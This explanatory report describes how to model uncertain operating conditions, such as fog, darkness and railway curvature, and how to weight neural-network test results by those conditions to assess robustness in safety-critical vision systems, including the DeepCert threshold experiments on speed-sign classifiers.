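# Modelling uncertain operating conditions to assess the robustness of deep neural networks in safety-critical systems

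## Neural networks, accuracy tests and operating conditions

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Cars, trains and robots use such networks to detect obstacles, signals and people in camera images. A network that performs well on test images may still perform badly in fog, at night or through a dirty lens. These states of the environment or the sensor are *operating conditions*, and the set of conditions in which a system should work safely is its *operational design domain*, or ODD. Engineers who assess robustness try to estimate how a network's errors grow as conditions worsen, and how often it will fail in use. The second estimate depends on how often conditions such as fog or darkness will occur, which is uncertain.

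Inside the network, numbers pass through layers of simple computing units called neurons. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that each neuron has weights and an activation threshold, which together determine what it passes to the next layer, and that a network is "deep" when it has many layers. To train the network, developers supply a large number of images labelled with the right answers, without writing down what a pedestrian, for example, looks like. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network gets as many of the training images right as possible.

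In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a wrong answer to the line of code that produced it and correct that line. This doesn't work for a neural network. When a classifier labels a cat as a dog, to use an example from Wiesbrock (2026) in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, the error comes from all the weights together, and nobody knows what any single weight stands for. Developers can retrain the network on more images of the kind that failed, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) cites earlier work by Vasiljevic and colleagues in which further training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types, and training on several types could slightly lower performance. In Wiesbrock's view, some wrong answers will always remain, so one failed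 test proves very little and only a count over many tests can show whether a system is good enough.

### What an accuracy figure measures

The usual measure of a network's performance is accuracy, the share of a test set that the network gets right. A test set is a collection of inputs, with known correct answers, that developers keep separate from the training data. A network that labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly has an accuracy of 94%.

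In Hendrycks and Dietterich's formulation, a network f is tested on inputs x with correct labels y, drawn from a distribution D. Accuracy estimates the probability that f(x) = y for a pair (x, y) drawn at random from D. A larger test set improves the estimate, but only for D. Accuracy therefore predicts performance in use only if we assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs.

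*Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) treats accuracy as the probability of success under the testing conditions only. Its example is a car whose perception network is trained and tested in Palo Alto and then used in Seattle, where weather patterns differ. The *test distribution* gives the proportion of each operating condition in the test set, while the *condition distribution* gives the probability of each condition in use.

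Wiesbrock uses the example of a cat-and-dog classifier to show how much a mismatch between test images and operating conditions can change the measured accuracy. A supplier promises a German customer that the classifier will be right 90% of the time. Long experience has shown that it recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two experienced testers, who each assemble 1,000 images.

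| Test images | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Actual mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Tester 1 would accept the system and Tester 2 would reject it, although both calculated their scores correctly. The whole gap between 94% and 86% comes from the mix of animals in their test images. The testers' shares of cats differ by 80 percentage points and the classifier's recognition rates for the two animals differ by 10, so the scores differ by 80% of 10, or 8 points. If the classifier recognised both animals equally well, the mix would not affect the score. Chance is too small to explain the gap, since it typically moves a score like these by about one percentage point with 1,000 images, and a million images in the same proportions would still give 94% and 86%.

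Both testers can correct this without taking more pictures. If they report the results for cats and dogs separately and weight them by the actual mix, both get 90.7%. This requires knowing the actual mix and using fine enough categories. If cats photographed at dusk are harder to recognise than cats photographed at noon, "cat" is too coarse a category, and the 95% accuracy for cats will vary with the time of day.

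The same arithmetic applies to weather. As an invented example, suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog. If one test image in a hundred is foggy, the measured miss rate is about 1.2%. On a coast road that is foggy a tenth of the time, the same network misses 2.9%. If the test set contains no fog, weighting cannot correct the estimate because there are no fog results to weight.

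### Safety-critical systems and the causes of error

An error rate that is only a nuisance in a photo album can be intolerable in a safety-critical system. Tambon and colleagues call a system safety-critical when its failure can lead to death or serious injury, severe damage to equipment, or harm to the environment. Their standard examples are aircraft and cars. Wiesbrock remarks that we may well be satisfied with one misclassification in 10,000. But a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so that rate would mean three or four misclassifications per hour of driving. A single misclassified frame seldom matters, because the next frame usually corrects the error. However, errors with a common cause, such as fog, which can last for hours, tend to occur in consecutive frames.

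The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a case of this kind. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The agency counted nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. It was concerned that the system does not reliably detect when glare or airborne obscurants have degraded its cameras, or does not warn the driver properly. In the crashes it reviewed, the system alerted the driver immediately before impact or not at all. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the software that detects degraded vision might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded its preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. The inquiry was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA,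 in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asked Tesla for more data about what it still called a "potential failure".

We cannot calculate a failure rate from nine crashes among some 2.4 million vehicles without knowing how long those cars had driven in glare or fog with the system engaged. The actual number of crashes may also be higher, because the agency believes limitations in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting.

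Attacks and hardware faults can make a network fail, as can natural conditions such as glare and fog. An *adversarial* input is one that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, to produce a wrong answer. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) includes among its threat scenarios a sticker on a vehicle that causes the network to classify the vehicle as empty road. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) deals with temporary faults in memory and processors that corrupt individual bits in the weights or intermediate results, so the answer can be wrong even when the image is perfect.

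Standards for road vehicles treat these causes separately. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), addresses hazards that arise because a specification or a component's performance is inadequate, even though nothing has broken. It leaves faults to the ISO 26262 series and excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks.

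The division is by cause, but different causes can produce similar symptoms. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that bit errors can produce impulse noise, a scatter of wrongly coloured pixels, which a tester could easily blame on a poor camera. Pavlitska and colleagues add that the same sensitivity to small input changes underlies both accidental failures and successful attacks.

For an assessor, natural conditions differ from attacks because they have a meaningful frequency. Fog occurs at a site about as often whichever network is installed, so an assessor can average the network's performance over foggy and clear hours. An attacker, by contrast, chooses an input because the network gets it wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define adversarial robustness as worst-case performance under small changes tailored to the classifier, and robustness to corruptions such as fog and blur as average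 performance. The rest of this report covers natural conditions.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Whether fog will lie on a railway line in a valley on a given morning is a matter of chance, and even someone who knew the local fog statistics perfectly could not be certain the night before. This uncertainty is *aleatory*, and *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025) attributes it to the inherent variability of the phenomenon. The frequency of fog there over the years has a definite value, but the railway's planners may not know it. Uncertainty from imperfect knowledge is *epistemic*.

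Suppose that observers have recorded fog on 10 mornings out of 200. They would estimate its frequency at 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%. With 100 foggy mornings out of 2,000, the interval would narrow to roughly 4% to 6%, but whether tomorrow is foggy would remain as much a matter of chance as before. These intervals treat each morning as independent. Real fog comes in spells, so they should be wider. The invented network above, with miss rates of 1% without fog and 20% in fog, would miss 1.6% of pedestrians overall if the fog frequency were 3%, and 2.7% if it were 9%. The 20% figure may be just as uncertain if it is based on a few dozen foggy images.

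Many texts define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data will remove, and *JUCAL* (2026) likewise expects it to shrink as training data accumulate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that this is true of only some epistemic uncertainty. More data of the same kind can leave a gap in knowledge unchanged, in which case a different kind of data is needed. For example, if the observers go out only in July, ten more years of July observations will not show how foggy the valley is in November.

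*JUCAL* notes that aleatory uncertainty can also be reduced in practice by measuring additional variables. For example, a visibility sensor beside the track replaces a guess about this morning's fog with a reading. This is one reason to predict failures during operation as well as before deployment.

### Origins

The practice of attaching probabilities to conditions of use comes from software reliability engineering, where the distribution of conditions is called the *operational profile*. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) cites a 1993 work by Musa for the idea. In Musa's version, as *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) describes it, the profile consists of the types of run that a program performs, each with its probability of occurrence. The 2021 paper applied the profile to neural networks, but warned that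 reliability methods built for conventional software do not account for a network's fragility or the enormous number of dimensions in its inputs. The operational design domain (ODD) is a concept from automated driving. The definition that Wiesbrock quotes covers limits of environment, geography and time of day, along with traffic and road features. An ODD defined this way sets a boundary but contains no frequencies, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that autonomous vehicles need probabilities within the domain as well as a list of possible scenarios. The present form of systematic testing of image networks under bad conditions dates from ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 after an earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). It applies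 15 types of computed corruption, including fog, snow, frost and motion blur, at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition. Their definition of corruption robustness allows for the real-world frequency of each corruption, but the benchmark's summary score does not use such frequencies. It scales each type's errors against those of an older network and then weights all 15 types equally, so frost counts as much as fog regardless of where the system will run.

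## Describing the operating conditions and how often each occurs

To weight a network's results by operating condition, an assessor needs a list of the relevant conditions, a way to divide each into classes, and a probability for every combination of classes. Standards help with the list, but the probabilities are harder to obtain because weather offices and railways publish figures for one condition at a time, while several conditions occur together in operation.

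### From conditions to cells

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives such a list for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a free space and parks. It starts with an ability graph, a diagram that breaks the car's task into smaller abilities and links each one to the outside conditions it depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on weather, sun angle, lighting and the surrounding infrastructure.

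Next they take a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace its causes in a fault tree, which splits an unwanted event into the events that could cause it. When an event cannot be split further, they list the conditions that could trigger it. For a failure to detect the object, these include rain, fog, snow, illumination, sun angle, road curvature and the car's own speed.

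Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that fault trees are unsuitable for AI systems because they come from hardware safety, where parts fail at random, whereas software fails because of its design. This objection is weaker here because Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use the tree to find operating conditions, not to calculate failure rates. However, a fault tree contains only the causes its makers thought of.

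Each condition then gets a unit, and the analysts cut its scale into classes:

| Variable | Unit | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility in metres | 1,610 and over; 805–1,610; 244–805; 60–244; under 60 |
| Rain | Centimetres per hour | Under 0.25; 0.25–0.77; 0.77 and over |
| Snow | Visibility in kilometres | 1 and over; 0.5–1; under 0.5 |
| Ambient light | Lux | Five classes, from sunlight to an overcast night |
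| Vehicle lighting | Lux | 50–150; under 50 |
| Speed | Kilometres per hour | 60 and over; 31–60; under 31 |

A *cell* is a combination of one class from each variable, and might include visibility of 60–244 metres, moderate rain and twilight. These six variables produce 5 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 1,350 cells. Ten variables with four classes each would produce 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, and an eleventh would bring the total to about 4.2 million. Many of these cells are practically impossible, such as heavy snow on a hot afternoon, but the list of classes alone doesn't show which ones.

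Wiesbrock proposes dividing the operating conditions until the network's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each cell. He adapts this rule from the testing of ordinary software, where any two tests from the same class should be equally good at revealing a given error. If the failure rate is the same throughout a cell, it doesn't matter which examples from that cell are in the test set. If a network works in fog with 200 metres' visibility but fails at 80 metres, the 60–244 metre class needs splitting, because two sites with the same amount of fog in that class could have very different failure rates. If the network performs equally well at any visibility above 805 metres, the top two fog classes can be merged.

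The rule is hard to apply. Whether a division satisfies it depends on the network, so cells that suit one version may be too coarse for the next. An assessor can check it only by testing in several parts of each cell, and every further division leaves fewer test images and weather observations per cell. Wiesbrock concedes that finding such a division systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources. He still recommends making the model as fine as possible, because he considers any approximation of the real population better than none. That is reasonable advice for describing a site, but it does not help an assessor who has only three test images in a cell.

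Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance adjust the boundaries of the ODD by training a decision tree, a model made up of yes-or-no questions, on simulated journeys to learn the conditions in which the car stays safe. A person needs to check the tree's rules. In certain light, two of the published rules place driving above 57 km/h in heavy rain inside the ODD when the fog value is below about 2,615, and outside it when the value is higher. If the value is visibility in metres, as in their table of classes, these rules allow the car to drive fast in thick fog but not in clearer air. This is more likely due to gaps in the simulated journeys than to anything about the car.

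### Taxonomies and ontologies written by experts

Engineers can base some lists of operating conditions on published standards. In ISO 34503, ISO (2023) sets requirements for a *taxonomy* of conditions for automated driving, meaning a hierarchy of categories and subcategories. Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) gives the three top categories as scenery (roads, bridges and traffic lights), environment (weather and other atmospheric conditions) and dynamic elements (everything that moves). The standard drew on PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, which BSI (2025), the British standards body, has since reissued as guidance on using ISO 34503. ASAM (2025), a standards organisation for the car industry, published OpenODD 1.0, a format for writing an ODD as computer-readable rules that include or exclude particular conditions.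 For rail, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes its definition of the ODD from the 2025 specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004.

A taxonomy describes the world in which vehicles move, while an ODD is specific to one system. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) calls that whole world (terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic) the *operational domain*. The ODD is only part of it and changes whenever the sensors or design change. The paper therefore argues against the common phrase "ODD taxonomy", which ISO 34503 also uses. Engineers who copy the standard's categories have a checklist of what exists on roads, but they still have to find out which items affect their system's camera and network.

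An *ontology* adds the relations between the items. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. A taxonomy would list the ranges of landing speed and visibility, and an ontology would also record that some values of the two do not belong together. Experts can often set the ranges easily, but Christensen and colleagues consider the relations almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as weather.

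Even a perfect ontology of operating conditions would not specify how often each one occurs. For this reason, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) represents each context in which an autonomous vehicle drives as a probability distribution over scenarios. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* lists quantifying exposure statistically as one use of OpenODD, but someone still has to supply the frequencies.

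### An ODD derived from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, avoid the expert's list of relations by deriving the ODD from records of past operation. Each record is a set of measured conditions, which they treat as a point in a space with one axis per variable. The ODD is then the region close enough to the recorded points, and they construct it as follows:

1. Merge records that the measuring equipment cannot tell apart.
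2. Centre a bell-shaped function, called a *kernel*, on each remaining point. It has the value 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Points with near neighbours get wide kernels and isolated points get narrow ones.
3. Combine the kernels into a single score for any condition x, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …, where α₁, α₂ and so on are the individual kernels. If two kernels have the value 0.5 at x and the rest are zero there, the score is 0.75.
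4. If there are conditions known to lie outside the ODD, shrink the kernels that contribute most there until the score falls below a fixed limit.
5. Choose a threshold for membership with the help of valid records held back from the earlier steps, so that at most a chosen share of future valid records, for example 10%, would fall outside.

A simpler method would be to draw the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. But the hull also covers gaps in the real conditions, such as combinations of speed and altitude that are impossible or unsafe. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system after removing one region from the records. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when they supplied the region's points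 as known exclusions.

They also ran the method on the system's vertical and horizontal parts, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. They already knew the true ODD for these parts, so they could check the result against a million sample points. More than 99% of the points the method accepted belonged to the true ODD. But at the threshold chosen for 10% exclusion, it accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% limit applies to further records from the same source, but many of the sample points lay in large parts of the ODD that the records did not cover, so the method had no basis for including them.

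A region built this way therefore leaves out valid conditions missing from the recordings and includes unsafe conditions that were recorded. For cars, the ODD would leave out December fog if the fleet had recorded only in summer, and would include dangerous glare if the fleet had often driven into it. Christensen and colleagues state both limits and add that they have not evaluated what happens when operation differs from the recording period. They describe the result as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case.

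The region also does not give a condition distribution. Because the method merges repeated records, a state that occurred once shapes the region as much as one that occurred a thousand times. The counts are still in the documentation, and an assessor could use them to estimate frequencies separately.

### Where the probabilities come from

The probability of a single condition is often easy to find. Wiesbrock takes the annual frequency of heavy rain and fog in Germany from meteorological records, and gives each season a probability of 25%. For wind speed, he uses a Weibull distribution, a standard family of curves that fits German wind data. A program can calculate the probability of "strong wind" from the curve, and recalculate it if the boundary between wind classes changes. Railway institutes can supply the proportions of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines, and traffic counts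 provide those of vehicles and pedestrians. Where no counts exist, experts estimate the frequencies.

These figures need some care because a weather record gives shares of hours, while the condition distribution should give shares of the inputs that the network will process. On a railway with no night service, for example, darkness will make up a smaller share of the inputs than of the hours in a year, and morning fog possibly a larger one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) also distinguishes the distribution over categories that people have described, such as weather and road type, from the distribution of the sensor data. It further distinguishes collected data, which are only a sample, from the real distribution, which can change as the world does. Frequencies that were right when the network entered service may therefore become inaccurate.

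The larger difficulty is that single-variable figures leave open how often conditions coincide. Take an invented site where there is fog 10% of the time and it is night 30% of the time. If fog is equally likely by day and by night, foggy nights have a probability of 10% × 30% = 3%. But fog often gathers at night, and in that case the probability could be 8%:

| Cell | Fog independent of night | Fog gathers at night |
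|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 63% | 68% |
| Clear night | 27% | 22% |
| Foggy day | 7% | 2% |
| Foggy night | 3% | 8% |

Fog occurs 10% of the time and night 30% of the time in both columns, so these figures don't establish which column describes the site. A network that performs poorly in fog at night will fail more often if the second column is the correct one.

### Storing the dependencies in a Bayesian network

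A *Bayesian network* stores such a joint distribution compactly, as a diagram with tables of probabilities. It is not a neural network. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. The arrows must not form a loop. For the site where fog gathers at night, the network would have an arrow from time of day to fog and would store three numbers: it is night 30% of the time, and there is fog in 27% of night hours and 3% of day hours. Multiplying 30% by 27% gives the 8% for foggy nights, after rounding.

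With two variables this saves nothing, since the four cells also need only three numbers (the fourth follows because they add up to 100%). But a full table for ten variables with four classes each needs 1,048,575 numbers, while a Bayesian network needs at most 399 if no variable depends directly on more than two others. The network also makes random test conditions easy to generate, because a program can draw the season first, then the temperature given the season, then the precipitation given the temperature, and so on down the arrows.

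Wiesbrock considers even this too laborious for a realistic ODD. Someone has to fill in the probability of each class for every combination of the variables above it, and few people know, for example, how likely fog is at dawn in October at 4°C. If an engineer splits a class in two, the tables that involve that class have to change.

### Completing the distribution from partial knowledge

Wiesbrock's alternative is the *probabilistically extended ontology*, or PEON. He published it in September 2026 as a technical report for ITPower Solutions, the Berlin engineering company where he works. A PEON is an ontology with a probability attached to each of its cells. The modeller enters only single-variable distributions and a rough description of each dependency, and a program calculates the rest.

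In the weather example, the modeller starts with the factors that affect a camera image: precipitation, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. These factors depend on each other. Snow comes mainly in winter, when the sun is low, and fog is more likely in the morning and evening than at midday. Wiesbrock adds season, time of day and temperature as common causes, so that the arrows can run from causes to effects without forming a loop. The modeller enters a distribution for each variable separately, ignoring the arrows for the moment.

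The modeller then describes each arrow. The simplest description is a logical rule, for example that snow falls only when it is cold. To turn the rule into probabilities, the program looks for a *coupling*, which is a joint distribution whose totals match the single-variable distributions already entered. Suppose it is cold 20% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If the two were independent, it would snow in warmer weather 4% of the time. The rule sets that probability to zero, and the totals then determine the other three: snow in the cold 5%, cold without snow 15%, and neither 80%. If the modeller had entered 25% for snow, no coupling could satisfy the rule, which would expose a mistake.

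Most dependencies are looser than this. Temperature tends to rise until the middle of the day and fall afterwards, so the modeller draws a curve F that gives a typical temperature for each time of day. The program then chooses the coupling whose probability lies as close to the curve as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of d(T, F(t)) × p(T, t) over all pairs of temperature T and time t, where d measures distance and p(T, t) is the joint probability of T and t.

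Mathematicians call this the transport problem. In the version that Wiesbrock borrows from the mathematician Cédric Villani, a city's bakeries have to deliver all their bread to its shops at the lowest total cost. Each bakery's output and each shop's demand are fixed, as the single-variable distributions are here, and only the deliveries can vary. If the bakeries and shops stand along two parallel lines, the cheapest plan is for the first bakery to supply the first shop and send whatever is left over to the next.

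The railway example uses this rule. Wiesbrock orders the lines from urban through regional and freight to high-speed, and orders the curves from sharp to almost straight. He then describes the dependency with the single word "linear", because a line further along the first list tends to have curves further along the second. His model gives urban lines a probability of 10% and freight lines 40%. With invented figures for the rest, and three classes of curve, the coupling looks like this:

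| Type of line | Sharp curve | Gentle curve | Almost straight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Regional | 20% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Freight | 0% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| High-speed | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |

The pattern is right but too strict, because it implies that regional lines never run straight and that every section of an urban line bends sharply. Wiesbrock therefore adds noise. The program weights each combination by exp(−β × distance²), where distance is measured from the curve, and then rescales the rows and columns until the totals are correct again. A large β keeps the probability close to the curve, and at β = 0 the two variables become independent.

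Finally, the program converts each coupling into the tables of a Bayesian network. In the table above, regional lines account for 30% and regional lines with sharp curves for 20%, so a section of a regional line has a sharp curve with a probability of two-thirds. To produce a test track, the program draws a type of line and a number of sections from three to seven, then a length, curvature and direction for each section. It picks exact lengths and radii at random within their classes. This step relies on the stopping rule, because the exact radius is unimportant only if the network's failure rate is the same throughout the class.

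Wiesbrock does not test a network in the report. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary PEON of a railway to generate test scenes and render them in simulators, as prototypes for testing an object detector. Wiesbrock says the next step is a thorough trial on a real AI system, with a comparison against conventional methods. Several of his probabilities are only illustrative, and his model of moving trains and cars leaves out all dependencies between them, even that drivers slow down before a level crossing. The evidence for the general idea comes from experiments that he and colleagues published in 2024. On a simple example, even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of classes regardless of how often they occur.

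The method's main weakness is that the coupling comes from the modeller's description and not from data about the two variables together. For the fog-and-night site, if we describe the dependency as "fog goes with night" and apply Wiesbrock's recipe, the probability of a foggy night is 3% at β = 0, 8% at a β of about 1.26, and 10% with no noise. All three values are compatible with the two single-variable figures. The program's output depends on the chosen β, but it looks as precise as a measured frequency.

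Wiesbrock suggests checking the distributions and dependencies against empirical statistics. This would be easy for fog and darkness, because anyone can count foggy nights from a weather station's hourly visibility records, but that count also makes the coupling unnecessary. Couplings are more useful for pairs that nobody records together, such as fog and the number of people near a track, but the modeller's description of those pairs is also the hardest to check.

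### When the distribution itself is uncertain

A range of probabilities can express epistemic uncertainty about how often a site has foggy nights. If it is foggy 10% of the time and night 30% of the time, the probability of a foggy night can be anywhere from 0%, if fog occurs only by day, to 10%, if it occurs only at night. Each value in the range determines the probabilities of the other three combinations of fog or no fog with day or night, so the range represents a set of condition distributions. If local experts are sure only that fog is at least as likely by night as by day, the range narrows to between 3% and 10%. A season of hourly visibility readings might narrow it much further.

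The frequency of each individual condition may be uncertain too. If the frequency of fog is known only to lie between 7% and 13%, and nobody knows how fog relates to darkness, the probability of a foggy night could be anywhere from 0% to 13%.

Wiesbrock notes that the couplings of two variables with n and m classes have (n − 1) × (m − 1) dimensions, which is how many numbers remain free once the single-variable distributions are fixed. Fog and night have two classes each, so one number is free, while two variables with four classes each leave nine free. For the ten variables in the earlier example, the single-variable distributions fix 30 of the 1,048,575 numbers in the full table. The other 1,048,545 have to come from assumptions or from data on several conditions at once.

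He also notes that the set of couplings is convex, so any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. The failure probability in operation is an average of the cells' failure rates, weighted by the cells' probabilities. For fog and night, its highest and lowest values therefore lie at the two ends of the range, so an assessor doesn't need to try the values in between.

An advantage of a range over a best guess is that it shows how uncertain a figure is. A PEON tends to hide this uncertainty when figures are missing. If the modeller enters no distribution for the number of pedestrians, for example, the program makes every permitted number equally likely. Someone reading the finished model cannot tell this default from a distribution based on a year of counting. Ranges can become too wide to support a decision, especially when a model has many variables and little data, but an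 assessor can then at least see which missing figure causes most of the width and collect that one first.

Ranges of this kind don't cover conditions that nobody listed. Wiesbrock's definitions assume that the ontology describes the ODD completely, so the probabilities of the listed cells add up to 100% even if something is missing. Suppose the model has variables for fog and darkness but none for dirt on the lens. Images taken through a dirty lens still fall into its cells, since each shows a clear or foggy scene by day or by night. Every cell then mixes images taken through clean and dirty lenses, and its failure rate depends on how often someone wipes the lens. If a change in the cleaning schedule raised that rate, the model would not show why.

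Other omissions are easier to notice. If observers at the site log conditions that fit none of the classes, such as smoke from a burning field, they can add an "other" class and estimate how often it occurs. They cannot test the network in that class until they know what it contains. Deriving the ODD from records does not solve the dirty lens problem either, because records that don't measure dirt provide no axis for it.

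## Measuring how much of a condition a network withstands

An assessor who has divided the operating conditions into cells still needs a failure rate for each cell, but it is hard to collect enough photographs for each. Many studies therefore add computed haze or rain to clear images and record the level at which the network begins to fail. These computed changes, called *synthetic perturbations*, also let an experimenter increase a condition in small, even steps, which is rarely possible with real weather.

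For a single image, the *robustness threshold* is the lowest intensity at which the network's output becomes wrong. For a whole test set, a curve shows the share of images that the network gets right at each intensity. If the network stays wrong on each image above that image's threshold, the thresholds determine the curve. Suppose network A's thresholds for four images are haze levels of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Its accuracy is 100% below 0.2, then falls to 75% at 0.2, 50% at 0.5, 25% at 0.6 and zero at 0.9. The average threshold is 0.55, which is also the area under the curve.

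If network B fails on all four images at exactly 0.55, it has the same average as network A. But at a site where haze never exceeds 0.4, network B makes no mistakes, while network A can fail on a quarter of the images. An assessor therefore needs the curve, or at least its lower end, as well as the average.

### Haze, contrast and blur as formulas

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, presented a tool that measures these curves for image classifiers. It describes each pixel by three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue, and changes them by a formula with an intensity e that runs from 0 to 1. For haze, the formula is

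x′ = (1 − e)x + eC

where x is the original pixel and C is the colour of the haze. Take a pixel in the red rim of a speed sign, with the values (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and white haze, (1, 1, 1). At e = 0.7 the red value becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.94, and the green and blue values become 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73. The result is a pale pink. A pixel in the white centre of the sign, with 0.9 for each colour, becomes 0.97. The rim and the centre used to differ by 0.8 in green and now differ by 0.24, because haze shrinks every difference between pixels to (1 − e) of its former size. At e = 1 the image is a blank sheet of the haze colour.

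The contrast formula imitates a camera that cannot cope with the range of brightness in a scene:

x′ = (x − 0.5e) / (1 − e), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

At e = 0.5, every value below 0.25 turns black and every value above 0.75 turns white, so details in the shadows and highlights disappear. To simulate blur, which can come from poor focus or grease and water on the lens, the program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve that widens as e increases.

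The three scales share only their end points, so a network that withstands haze of 0.6 and blur of 0.4 is not necessarily more robust to haze than to blur. The haze formula also applies the same amount of haze across the whole image, although real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

### The difference from adversarial robustness

Tests of adversarial robustness usually allow only small changes to each pixel. Haze at e = 0.7 is an ordinary road condition, but it changes the green value of the sign's rim by 0.63, far beyond the usual limits.

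Paterson and colleagues used formal verification to measure how much pixel change and haze their two smallest traffic-sign networks, 1A and 1B, could withstand. For one image, an attacker could make 1A fail by changing each pixel by up to 0.002, but needed up to 0.006 for 1B. 1A withstood more haze, failing at 0.623 compared with 0.525 for 1B. For another image, both networks had the same pixel limit of 0.002, but 1A withstood twice as much haze.

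Training against attacks doesn't reliably help in bad weather either. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested networks on ImageNet-C. Adversarial training helped most with blur, and training on images with random noise helped most with noise. In fog and at altered contrast, both gave much worse results than ordinary training. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against attacks made predictions considerably more stable under common small changes, so robustness to attacks and robustness to common changes can overlap, but an assessor can't infer how a network will perform in fog from a good adversarial score.

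### Searching for the threshold

*DeepCert* uses a binary search to find the threshold, the intensity at which the output becomes wrong. After checking that the network gets the original image right, the program tests e = 0.5. If the output is wrong, the program searches between 0 and 0.5, and if the output is right, between 0.5 and 1. Each further test halves the interval, and the program stops when the interval is narrower than 0.002. This takes about nine runs of the network for each image, whereas raising the intensity in steps of 0.002 could take 500.

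For an image with a threshold of 0.37, the tests would begin like this:

| Haze level tested | Output | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wrong | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Right | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Wrong | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Right | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

Binary search is safe only if a network that has failed at one intensity also fails at all higher ones. Paterson and colleagues found an exception in a second set of experiments, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. One network recognised a truck at a haze level of 0.05, called it a car from about 0.07 to at least 0.15, recognised it again at 0.18, and called it a bird at 0.365. The binary search reported 0.365 as the threshold. It must have found the output correct at 0.25, after which it never tests a lower level. Formal verification revealed no other exception among the 30 photographs checked, but overstating a threshold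 is dangerous because it makes the network appear more robust than it is.

### Six networks for speed signs

The main *DeepCert* experiment used seven classes of German speed sign, from 30 to 120 km/h, in images of 32 × 32 pixels. Paterson and colleagues trained two small networks, two larger ones of the same simple type, and two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. They tested all six on 4,110 images.

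| Network | Type | Accuracy on clear images |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Small, simple | 0.816 |
| 1B | Small, simple | 0.847 |
| 2A | Large, simple | 0.868 |
| 2B | Large, simple | 0.866 |
| 3A | Convolutional | 0.988 |
| 3B | Convolutional | 0.984 |

3A is the best choice by accuracy alone, although it leads 3B by only about 16 signs. It stays ahead through most of the haze range, but 3B is more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. Among the four simple networks, 2A has the best result on clear images but loses its lead with even a little haze. When contrast changes, 3B does better than 3A, and 2B does badly, although it does fairly well under haze.

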